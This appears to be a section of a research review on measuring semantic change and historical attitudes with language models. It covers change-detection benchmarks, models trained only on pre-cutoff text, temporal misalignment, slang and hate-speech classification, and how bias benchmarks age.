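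corrected distance = D(A, B) − ½ [ D(A, A) + D(B, B) ] = ½ ‖m(A) − m(B)‖²

where D is the average pairwise distance. This score is zero for the unchanged word and positive for the other three.

If the contextual embeddings of a word's occurrences form separate clusters, one for each sense, a researcher can also estimate each sense's share of the word's uses in each period. The researcher can then calculate how much of a change in a bias score came from changes in these shares, or simply drop the occurrences of *Black* that describe a colour.

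### The benchmark and the best detectors

The standard benchmark for detecting semantic change is SemEval-2020 Task 1, a competition that covers English, German, Swedish and Latin. Its English texts come from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. Aida and Bollegala (2025) describe its two tasks in *SCDTour*. In one, a program ranks words by how much they changed and is scored by rank correlation with human ratings. In the other, it decides whether each word changed at all. *Graft*, whose use shifted from fruit trees to surgery, counts as changed, while *chairman* counts as stable. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) adds similar benchmarks for Spanish, Norwegian and Chinese.

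The strongest systems use models that learned to judge whether two uses of a word share a sense. The training data consist of pairs of sentences containing the same word, with a label for "same sense" or "different sense". A common method adjusts the model to minimise

y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, k − d)²

for each pair, where d is the distance between the two vectors, y is 1 for the same sense and 0 for different senses, and k is a chosen margin. Pairs with the same sense move together. Pairs with different senses move apart until their distance reaches k, after which they no longer affect the training.

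The best-known model of this kind is XL-LEXEME, which Pierluigi Cassotti and colleagues published in 2023. *Tracking Temporal Dynamics of Vector Sets with Gaussian Process* (2025) describes it as the top performer on the benchmark, and *ReFRAME or Remain* (February 2026) still credited it with the best results. A newer model, *CALE* (2025), learns to compare senses across different words as well as within a single word. It did slightly better than XL-LEXEME at predicting how context changes the similarity between two words, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and that test does not involve change over time.

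Small differences in benchmark scores mean little because the word lists are short. The English list has 37 words, so a rank correlation of 0.75 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.86.

A good score on this benchmark also doesn't make a model suitable for measuring attitudes. *Immigrant* has the same sense in a hostile sentence as in a friendly one, so the training pushes the word's vectors in the two sentences together. As a model gets better at recognising senses, its vectors should contain less information about the associations that attitude studies measure. Such a model is more useful for checking word lists. It could flag *gay*, which gained a new sense, and keep *daughter*, which had the same sense in the 1830s but different associations.

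### Sentiment, intensity and breadth

Some researchers divide semantic change into several dimensions instead of measuring it as a single distance. In 2024, Naomi Baes, Nick Haslam and Ekaterina Vylomova proposed three for the social sciences. Sentiment is how positive or negative a word's associations are, intensity is how emotionally strong they are, and breadth is how varied the word's uses are. For example, *trauma* became broader when people began using it for psychological harm as well as bodily wounds.

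They calculate the first two from human ratings of the words that appear near the target word, and the third from the average distance between sentences that contain it. Separating these measures is useful for studying attitudes because a word for a group can become more negative without becoming broader in meaning. But the ratings come from present-day people, so the sentiment score has the problem described earlier for words like *strange*. The breadth score doesn't use ratings, but it rises whenever a corpus adds a new kind of text.

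Other methods try to show which meaning a word has moved towards. Aida and Bollegala return to word embeddings with one vector per word and look for axes that people can interpret. They accept that contextual embeddings detect change more accurately, but find them harder to interpret because each word has so many vectors. In their results, the strongest axis for *graft* is associated with words such as *pear* and *sycamore* in the early period and *pulmonary* and *respiratory* in the late one. *ReFRAME or Remain* counts how often a word appears in each type of situation, or frame, and uses changes in those counts as evidence that the meaning of a word such as *plane* has changed.

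### When a modern model reads an old sentence

Using one model for both periods avoids alignment, but most models were trained on recent text. Simons and colleagues warn that such models may flatten or misrepresent historical concepts. If an old sentence contains few clues, as in "he was a gay companion", the model is likely to represent the word in the sense that was most common in its training data. The vectors for the earlier period then shift towards the modern sense, so the measured change is too small.

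The vector a language model produces for *immigrant* in a sentence from 1850 depends partly on that sentence and partly on what the model learned about the word from the internet. A bias score based on that vector would therefore mix the attitudes of two periods. Training a separate model on each period would prevent this, but researchers would again have to align the models' vectors to compare periods.

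With generative models, researchers can take a more direct approach and ask the model to answer as a person of the past. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether this works in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* by giving GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 and asking it to continue them in the same style. They then used a second model, trained to date American prose, to assess the continuations. Most looked like twenty-first-century writing, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period closely, although its prose was less coherent.

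Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked better. After about 2,000 examples, a smaller version of GPT-4o fooled the dating model, but human experts were harder to fool. For a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 250 passages about subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors of the time often blamed on a fungus. They then showed experts four answers to a question and asked which one came from a real book of the period. The experts chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, and an answer from one of the two unmodified models 14 per cent.

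Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date has similar limits. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) with three kinds of question:

| What the model should ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| **A later fact** | who is president, as of 2022 | 82.5% |
| **A later word meaning** | *TikTok*, as of about 2010 | 70.0% |
| **A later event that affects the answer** | the year of the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018 | 19.2% |

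In the last example, a model trained on no information about Covid-19 would give 2020, the year originally planned, but the models usually gave 2021. Research on attitudes is mostly like this third case, because later events such as the civil rights movement influence what a model generates about a group even when no question mentions them.

The 70 per cent success rate for word meanings is also generous, because it counts any case where the instruction moves the model's definition closer to the old meaning, even if the definition remains closer to the new one. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the third kind of question, with success rates between 48 and 72 per cent, but no better than GPT-4o on word meanings. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to recall relevant knowledge works better than asking directly, again with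 the largest gains on the third kind of question.

The newest commercial models imitate period style far better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. When GPT-6 Astra writes a passage for a given year, a model that estimates when texts were written usually places it within four years of the target. But the passages exaggerate whatever seems most unlike the present. Characters say *thee* and *thou* where nobody would have, and women can become implausibly pious. The best model scored 71.7 on writing tasks, compared with an average of 90 for genuine period answers. Such exaggeration is especially harmful in a study of attitudes, because a caricature of Victorian women would make the change since then look larger than it was.

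### Models that have read only old text

A historical language model avoids these problems because it is trained only on text written before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, Talkie. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) applies the same approach to classical Chinese.

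| | TypewriterLM | Talkie | Lüshi-1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size (parameters)** | 7.24 billion | 13 billion | 0.98 billion |
| **Training text** | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 1.28 billion characters |
| **Period** | 1700–1913 | before 1931 | before 1840 |
| **Tuned to answer questions** | yes | yes | no |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are words or parts of words.

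All three projects have to solve the same two problems. The first is leakage, when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. The second comes from instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing a text. The data for this training usually comes from living people or modern language models, so it can bring back the views that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

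### TypewriterLM

Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. The rest includes books from the British Library, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Luo and colleagues selected texts by date and removed later additions such as library stamps, web addresses and catalogue entries. They built the model's vocabulary of word pieces using only the old texts.

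They tested the cutoff with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The first test measures how much a description of each event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P is the probability the model assigns to the text. The average rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff to 1.60 for later ones, while a modern model's scores stayed roughly flat.

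In the second test, the model had to explain an event and give its year. The version with the most instruction tuning added something correct to the description for 20.3 per cent of the events before the cutoff and 0.6 per cent of those after it, or about seven of 1,168. The low second figure is some evidence that the model contains little information from after the cutoff, but the test would miss much of any such information, since the model added correct details for only a fifth of the earlier events.

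Luo and colleagues found that their model contained information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and that an earlier version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to a probable source, long-running serials that libraries catalogue under the year of the first volume. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so its volumes from the 1960s passed the date filter. Such leaks matter for research on attitudes because twentieth-century debates about race could influence the model even if its output never mentions a recent event. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not easily detect later social values.

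In instruction tuning, Luo and colleagues restrict the words the model can learn to use in its answers. Every word in an example answer must come from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as *the* and *this*. A program rejects any answer that breaks this rule. For the first 1,000 examples, Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions to fit the answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after that period. Luo and colleagues then trained the historical model to write questions. This produced 287,860 more examples after another model filtered out incoherent ones.

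This tuning is stricter than that of other historical models, but it doesn't exclude every modern influence. Modern models helped choose which examples to keep, and someone can follow a rule about individual words and still use old words to express a modern idea.

Another limitation is that the model's answers do not represent the language or opinions of 1913, because it was trained on two centuries of text at once, most of it from the nineteenth century. In a small test, the model defined nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation. It gave senses associated with industrialisation for *train*, *wheel*, *traffic* and *gear*, defining a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive". It gave earlier senses for *coach*, *stamp*, *matches*, *fellow* and *railway*.

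### Talkie

Talkie's texts include books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date had entered the public domain in the United States. Later text can still get in through misdated documents or through introductions and footnotes added to old books. The researchers built a classifier to find such documents by detecting anachronistic sequences of words.

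The filter missed some later text. An early version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters could name laws that President Roosevelt signed in 1933, and the current version can give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. In a test with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, Talkie nevertheless predicted the descriptions less well for events after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s.

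Scanning errors are an even larger problem for language models than for word embeddings. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scanned text learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into old text.

The first stage of Talkie's instruction tuning uses old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. For example, a request for a dish can be paired with its recipe from a cookbook. The later stages depend more on modern models. Talkie learned to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, Talkie trained on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

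Levine and colleagues accept that this makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After the process, the smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. That fault is easy to notice, but a modern judge could also reward polite or balanced answers about women or foreigners, which would be much harder to detect. Researchers studying attitudes would therefore do better to start from the untuned version, which Levine and colleagues have also released. Levine's team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on text from the web, so researchers can check whether a difference comes from the period or the type of model.

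### A cutoff for books without dates

The open collections of classical Chinese do not record when each book was written, so Liu had to date the books before applying a cutoff. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered modern material.

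For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 9,643 books using their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Liu then removed books and paragraphs with signs of later writing, such as the names of emperors' reigns after 1850. The final corpus has 12,262 books, including Buddhist and Daoist collections that Liu kept without dating each book.

Liu also searched for signs that the filter had not used, because checking for the same ones again would only have confirmed that the filter ran. This search found 14 dates from the 1840s, at least four books that may be too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. Such notes are a particular risk in Chinese because modern editors wrote in much the same style as the original authors.

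Liu tested the model on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927, and compared its surprise with that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. The model's surprise was 0.958 times Qwen's for events up to 1820 and 1.326 times Qwen's for events after 1840. The second figure is 1.38 times the first, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.44. For other modern models, the same ratio was about 1.00.

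However, the ratio had been rising since the 1770s, long before the intended cutoff, and it rose faster from the 1820s. The court chronicles that supply much of the model's later text end in 1820, because scholars did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. To check whether this gap explained the faster rise, Liu trained two smaller models and gave only one of them the later court records and some other books, which added 2.7 per cent to its text. The two models' results were almost identical for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s on, when the added records begin. The test therefore measures which sources a model was trained on, and Liu puts the real limit of the original model's coverage closer to 1820.

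None of these surprise tests would detect a small number of late notes. Only one test revealed that the first model was badly contaminated. In that test, the model had to continue a list of reign names, and the character it ranked first begins a name that did not exist until after 1850. The new model ranked the same character 203rd.

Liu released no version with instruction tuning, which could have introduced modern views. The model can continue a text or estimate how likely a sentence is, but it cannot hold a conversation. Its training texts still have modern punctuation, which twentieth-century editors added.

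### What the models can reveal about past attitudes

Researchers can study attitudes with a historical model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different statements. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how probable each piece of advice is, according to the model, in different years, countries and types of writing. This could show, for instance, whether behaviour still condemned in conduct books was already accepted in novels.

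*Chronologic* includes a test of whether a model can support such an experiment. One question is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The right answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who argued that Indians had introduced it themselves. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British colonial report. Because people at the time disagreed, a model has to do more than reproduce a single view for the period.

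On questions that asked for a passage from a particular viewpoint, the untuned version of Talkie gave the highest probability to a right answer 24.9 per cent of the time. The other open models scored between 8.0 and 23.8 per cent. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed roughly 13 to 25 per cent of the time. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model is yet reliable enough for the conduct-book experiment.

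The surviving texts also come from a narrow part of society. Wealthy and educated people were more likely to write, and publishers and libraries chose what to keep. Luo and colleagues note that TypewriterLM's text is mainly American and British. The Old Bailey trial records, which are closer to ordinary speech, make up 0.07 per cent of it. Liu's collection leaves out 825 books that the program could not date, which makes poorly documented kinds of writing less likely to be included. A larger model trained on the same texts would be more fluent but would still reflect this selection.

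The limited amount of historical text makes it difficult to study change. A single model blends the language of its whole period, so measuring a trend requires several models with different cutoff dates. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues have built a family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. But if each model is trained on all the text used for the earlier ones, a new decade has little influence. Suppose a decade supplies 10 per cent of a model's text, and a new phrase makes up half of the relevant uses in that decade. Its share of the relevant uses in the whole text is only 5 per cent. Training each model on a single decade would avoid this dilution but leave much less text for each one.

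Surveys could provide an outside check, but they began late. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral judgements with answers to old Gallup polls. The researchers sampled the model 25 times on each of eight questions, such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her, and took its most common answer. That answer matched the majority's in the earliest available poll on five of the eight questions.

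That result is weak evidence, because tossing a coin would give at least five matches 36 per cent of the time. The polls also date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, so a mismatch could mean that opinion changed after 1930. The 1933 survey of Princeton students' stereotypes is closer to Talkie's cutoff. For TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840, researchers would need indirect records such as votes, laws, petitions or court verdicts.

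Even if Talkie's output matched the majority view perfectly, researchers would still not know how opinion was distributed. If Talkie generates a condemnation in 20 of 25 samples, it does not follow that 80 per cent of people condemned the subject. The proportion of condemning samples depends on who wrote about the subject, how often they wrote about it and how the researcher worded the question.

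### Experiments with historical models

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study people living now. They asked 240 adults in Britain and the United States to predict how an AI model would judge contested practices, such as the death penalty and interracial marriage. Half worked with Talkie and half with GPT-5.5. Before and after the task, all participants rated how much people value kindness and honesty today and how much people valued them 100 years ago.

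Before the task, both groups thought people had valued these qualities more in the past. Afterward, the Talkie group's average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

The experiment shows that encountering old opinions can change how people see the past, but it doesn't show that their new view is more accurate. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve practices, so participants saw the past mainly where it differs most from the present. Participants also knew which kind of model they had, and the models differed in size and style as well as in period. Comparing Talkie with its modern twin would remove some of these differences.

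Yakura and colleagues set four conditions for such experiments. Researchers should report whose writing the model learned from, test the complete system for knowledge from after the period studied, record exactly what participants saw, and measure how else the historical model differs from the comparison model. The test should cover the complete system because a modern safety filter or a hidden instruction could introduce later knowledge even when the training text contains none.

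Researchers have also proposed experiments on the models themselves. Yakura and colleagues imagine continuing to train two versions of a 1930 model up to 1950, one with text about the Second World War and one without. They admit that no one could verify the version without this text, since there is no record of a world without the war. In their 2025 paper, Underwood and colleagues suggest a more modest experiment with novels about the "New Woman", the independent heroine of fiction around 1900. Researchers would train models with and without these novels and compare what each model writes about marriage. A difference would show that the novels changed the written record, but researchers would still need evidence from readers, such as letters and diaries, to find out whether the novels changed their minds.

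## What happens when models trained on older text meet newer language

Historical language models are deliberately trained only on text up to a chosen date, but every language model's training text ends at some point. People go on using a model for months or years after that cutoff, while the language keeps changing. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) studies temporal misalignment, the gap between when a model's training text was written and when the text it is applied to was written. This gap matters for measuring attitudes because researchers use such models to label posts and articles as hostile or friendly. If the labels become less accurate from year to year, the errors can look like a change in attitudes.

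Some errors come from new words. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *hokangseu*, a Korean blend of "hotel" and "vacance" that means a holiday spent at a hotel near home. A model whose training text lacks the word has to infer its meaning from fragments of the two source words.

New senses of old words are harder for a model to detect than new words, because the spelling stays the same. *Gammon*, for example, means ham, but in Britain it also became a political insult. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hatevolution* that models miss the insult because they rely too heavily on the older meaning, which is more common in their training data.

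Models trained on older text can also lack newer facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models can tell genuine citations from invented ones. In four models, including GPT-5.1, the rate of false alarms (genuine citations flagged as invented) was 35 to 62 percentage points higher for newer papers, presumably because the models had never seen them. Rewording the prompt alone also changed the rate by 10 to 37 points.

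Finally, a word can keep its meaning while its social connotations change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite terms for Asian people that became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model trained on earlier text would underestimate the hostility of a post that used them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which classifies types of bias in AI systems, adds that a model with a fixed cutoff can repeat attitudes that were common when its text was written but have since become unacceptable.

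These causes are hard to separate in practice. *Gammon* changed its sense, usual topic and tone at the same time, and most experiments measure only the combined effect.

### The early experiments

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of language models with the same design and the same amount of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on 24,000 other documents from those two years. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

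perplexity = exp( −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(wₙ)] / n )

P(w) is the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

| Collection | Text from the test period included | Text ends in 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
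| **Larger news collection** | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| **Scientific abstracts** | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened over the two years. Its size also depends on how recent the comparison model's training text was. Documents from the test period made up 35 per cent of that text for the larger news collection but only 6 per cent for the smaller one, so the table doesn't show that one kind of news changes faster than the other.

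The older model performed worst on new words. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were far more common in the test period, such as *Novichok*, the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word occurred in a document and 76 the second time, if the first occurrence was still in the model's context. The model could then copy the word, but copying a word does not require any information about its meaning. The model also performed poorly on *MeToo* and *BlackLivesMatter*, where public discussion was changing along with the vocabulary.

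A model with 60 per cent more parameters predicted text better overall, but its performance on newer text declined at the same rate as the smaller model's. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this result alone is weak evidence about today's models.

Luu and colleagues tested how much misalignment affects practical tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative model, on labelled examples from one period at a time and tested it on others. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, the loss from misalignment is

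loss = S(t→t) − S(t′→t)

They fitted a line to these losses for each test period and averaged the slopes to get how many points a model loses for each step away from its training period. The steps differ in length between tasks, so only large differences in the table are meaningful.

| Task | Points lost per step |
|---|---|
| **Party of the politician who wrote a tweet** | 7.72 |
| **Publisher of a news article** | 5.46 |
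| **Summary of a news article** | 1.38 |
| **Type of name in a tweet (person, place or organisation)** | 0.96 |
| **Star rating of a restaurant review** | 0.26 |

The words people use to praise or criticise a restaurant hardly changed in six years, but political language changed a lot. A model trained on tweets from 2015 to identify the author's party scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what guessing would achieve, while a model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0. Changes in language explain only part of this gap. Republicans wrote more than two-thirds of the tweets in 2015, and Democrats wrote more than two-thirds in 2020. The presidency had also changed hands, so a tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020.

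A model can also perform poorly on text older than its training data. The model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 for a model trained on 2015 tweets. A researcher who applies a current model to text from many past years can therefore expect its accuracy to vary over the period.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, asked whether unlabelled text from the right month could repair the damage. They took comments from the discussion site Reddit for each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020. For every month, they continued BERT's pretraining, its general training in predicting words, on a million comments about news. They then fine-tuned the models to identify which of five political forums a comment came from. The table gives the average scores with 20,000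 labelled examples, where guessing would score 20:

| Extra pretraining | Labelled examples from all months | Labelled examples from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| **News comments from all months** | 43.84 | 46.02 |
| **News comments from the test month** | 43.81 | 46.12 |

Labelled examples from the right month raised the score by more than two points, but choosing the right month for the unlabelled text made almost no difference. The models still learned something from the unlabelled text, since each one predicted words best in comments from its own month. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that much of this improvement in word prediction came from names in the news, such as *Kavanaugh* when the judge was a Supreme Court nominee.

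All sides used those names, so knowing them did not help tell the forums apart. When President Trump dismissed Rex Tillerson as secretary of state in 2018, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for him and a user of another insulted him. Extra pretraining had taught the models which topics people discussed but not how each group discussed them. Three years is a short time for word meanings to change, however, and Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect the method to work better over decades, when linguistic drift and cultural shift add to the effects of events.

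### What larger models and web search have changed

Current models know far more new words than those of 2021, but still have trouble with words that appeared after their training. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 dated Korean neologisms, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The models had to define a word on its own, then with one sentence that used it. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions for five of the models, with words from before the cutoff first in each pair:

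| Model | Cutoff | Word alone | With one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | October 2023 | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 |
| **GPT-5** | September 2024 | 51.2 / 21.2 | 70.9 / 49.4 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | January 2025 | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | January 2026 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | February 2026 | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 |

The newer models, which are more capable in general, score higher than GPT-4o on both earlier and later words, but all five models still define later words only about a quarter to two-fifths as often as earlier ones. The comparison between models is rough because each was tested on a different list of later words.

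Models can fail to learn new words even when those words appeared before their training cutoff. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from its own cutoff year, probably because people had not yet written much about them. Older text can also outweigh newer text on the same subject. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about changing laws, cites an experiment in which eight models often gave outdated medical conclusions because older literature dominated their training text.

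Giving GPT-5.6 Sol one example sentence roughly doubled its score on later words. Lee and colleagues also found that an example helped with 1,785 Korean words from newspapers, raising the score of GPT-5.4's definitions from 7.49 to 8.69 out of 10. Across the nine models they tested, definitions were worse for more recent words, but the decline was smaller with an example. These results support retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Web search is a common form of retrieval, and Kim and colleagues report that it narrows the gap for new words but doesn't close it.

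Neither Korean test includes old words with new senses, because it is hard to establish when a sense first appeared. The best recent evidence therefore concerns new words, which are easier for models to handle. A model can detect that *hokangseu* is unfamiliar and look it up, but nothing obvious would prompt it to look up an old word with a new sense, such as *gammon*.

Kim and colleagues also asked models how words had been formed, for instance by blending or abbreviation, with and without their definitions. Seeing the definition raised the commercial models' average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words from after the training cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for earlier words. With definitions, the models were slightly more accurate on the words they had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's existing analysis of a word may make it harder for the model to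 use new information. They tested only word formation, so it is unclear whether the same applies to meaning.

The measured decline also depends on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff in eight leading models on questions that a language model wrote from scientific papers, but did find one on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A steady score on one test is therefore poor evidence that a model handles newer text as well as older text.

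Scores can also change over time for other reasons. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models on single years of web text and confirmed that they do worse on more distant years, especially later ones. They also found that GPT-5.6 was less accurate at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers, but more accurate on questions about more recent news. The papers end in 2025 and the news in 2020, both before the cutoff that Kim and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Sol. Missing training data therefore cannot easily explain either trend, and the difficulty of the questions may have changed.

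### Slurs, coded terms and identity labels

Programs that detect hate speech have to handle language that people change on purpose. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives *unalive* as an example of "algospeak". People write it on social media instead of "kill" or "suicide" to avoid automatic moderation. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that as fixed lists of hateful words go out of date, they miss new slurs and flag words that are no longer hateful.

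Language models do better than lists when the context contains clues, but coded terms often appear without any. In some French online groups, *Suédois* ("Swedes") is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports on a post saying that something was no more expensive than teachers and "Swedes", which GPT-4o-mini explained as a comparison of prices. A person who did not know the code would probably make the same mistake. *IYKYK* (2025) describes earlier research finding that models decode dog whistles (phrases with a hidden message for one group) better when told what a dog whistle is.

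The same problem affects sentiment classifiers. Chinese reviewers sometimes disguise complaints with words that sound similar, and *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found that even strong models often miss these disguises. Misspellings based on sound also contributed to the models' errors in predicting ratings. A sentiment classifier can therefore fail on reviews whose writers most want to hide their opinions, even though the language of ordinary restaurant reviews changes slowly.

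Reclaimed slurs cause the opposite error. *Queer* began as an insult, and many of the people it was aimed at now use it for themselves. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition to identify reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, explains that moderation systems often flag these harmless uses or miss real hate. One version of the task supplies only the text, and another adds information about the author, according to *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026). The author matters because people currently use these words in both friendly and hostile ways, sometimes in identical sentences. Newer training text cannot settle such cases if it doesn't show who is speaking.

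Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on queer slang in 1,024 sentences. When the models were given only the term, they sometimes defined it completely wrong. When they were also given the sentence, they made no such errors in the sample the researchers checked, although their definitions still missed some cultural nuance. The researchers had removed sentences with harmful or ambiguous uses, so the test shows that models can explain friendly slang but doesn't show whether they can tell it from abuse.

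Labels can also lose acceptance. *Negro* was a standard term in American newspapers until the 1960s, and many readers now find it offensive. A classifier trained on present-day judgements could flag a sympathetic article from 1955 as racist because of that word alone. Racism would then appear to decline as newspapers adopted *Black*, even if their articles had been equally sympathetic before the change.

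Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how hate-speech detection changes over time by running 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. GPT-4o had the highest average score, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model flags with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. Many other models also became worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying non-hateful ones. The researchers attribute this pattern to outdated word associations.

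The published scores point to another explanation. One model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post as not hateful. If a share p of the posts is not hateful, such a model has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) for that label. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 therefore imply that p rose from about 50 to 71 per cent. With these shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores for each year are enough to work out its error rates:

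| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Posts that people labelled hateful** | 50% | 29% |
| **Hateful posts that GPT-4o caught** | 81% | 81% |
| **Other posts that GPT-4o wrongly flagged** | 31% | 36% |
| **All posts that GPT-4o flagged** | 55% | 49% |

GPT-4o detected the same share of hateful posts in both years. Its F1 score fell mainly because hateful posts had become rarer in the sample, so false positives made up a larger share of the posts it flagged. The figures are approximate, but they give little evidence that the model was missing newer forms of hate.

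An imperfect classifier can also distort a trend. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have reported that the share of hateful posts fell from 55 to 49 per cent, when the share that human annotators labelled hateful fell from 50 to 29 per cent. Even if GPT-4o's error rates had stayed constant, they would have hidden about half of the decline, and the increase in false alarms hid more.

A second experiment isolated the effect of new vocabulary. The researchers took 341 pairs of sentences in which a neologism replaced an older expression with the same meaning, and checked whether each model's classification changed. It changed in 9 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o and 16 per cent for FLAN-T5-large. Some of these changes might occur with any rewording, so the test would be stronger if it also replaced old words with other old words.

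### When a bias test goes out of date

Benchmarks go out of date, as models do, and a test of factual knowledge with an old answer key can mark a correct current answer as wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that the answers of larger Qwen models agreed more with up-to-date search results than with outdated answer keys, so an old key penalises the better-informed models.

Outdated tests of social bias are harder to notice because they have no answer key to update. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used benchmark from 2020, pairs nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and a score of 50% counts as unbiased.

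Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 70 of 100 pairs. Years later, developers train a new model on recent text with the same prejudices, but writers have stopped using the labels and insults in 40 of the pairs. The new model has seen too little of those words to have a consistent preference, so it chooses the stereotype about half the time:

score = 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.5 = 62

The bias score falls from 70 to 62 although the model is just as biased in the language people now use. Rewriting the 40 pairs with current words would return the score to 70. A score can also rise when attitudes to a group have not changed. If an old label for the group survives mainly in hostile posts, a new model will link it with hostility.

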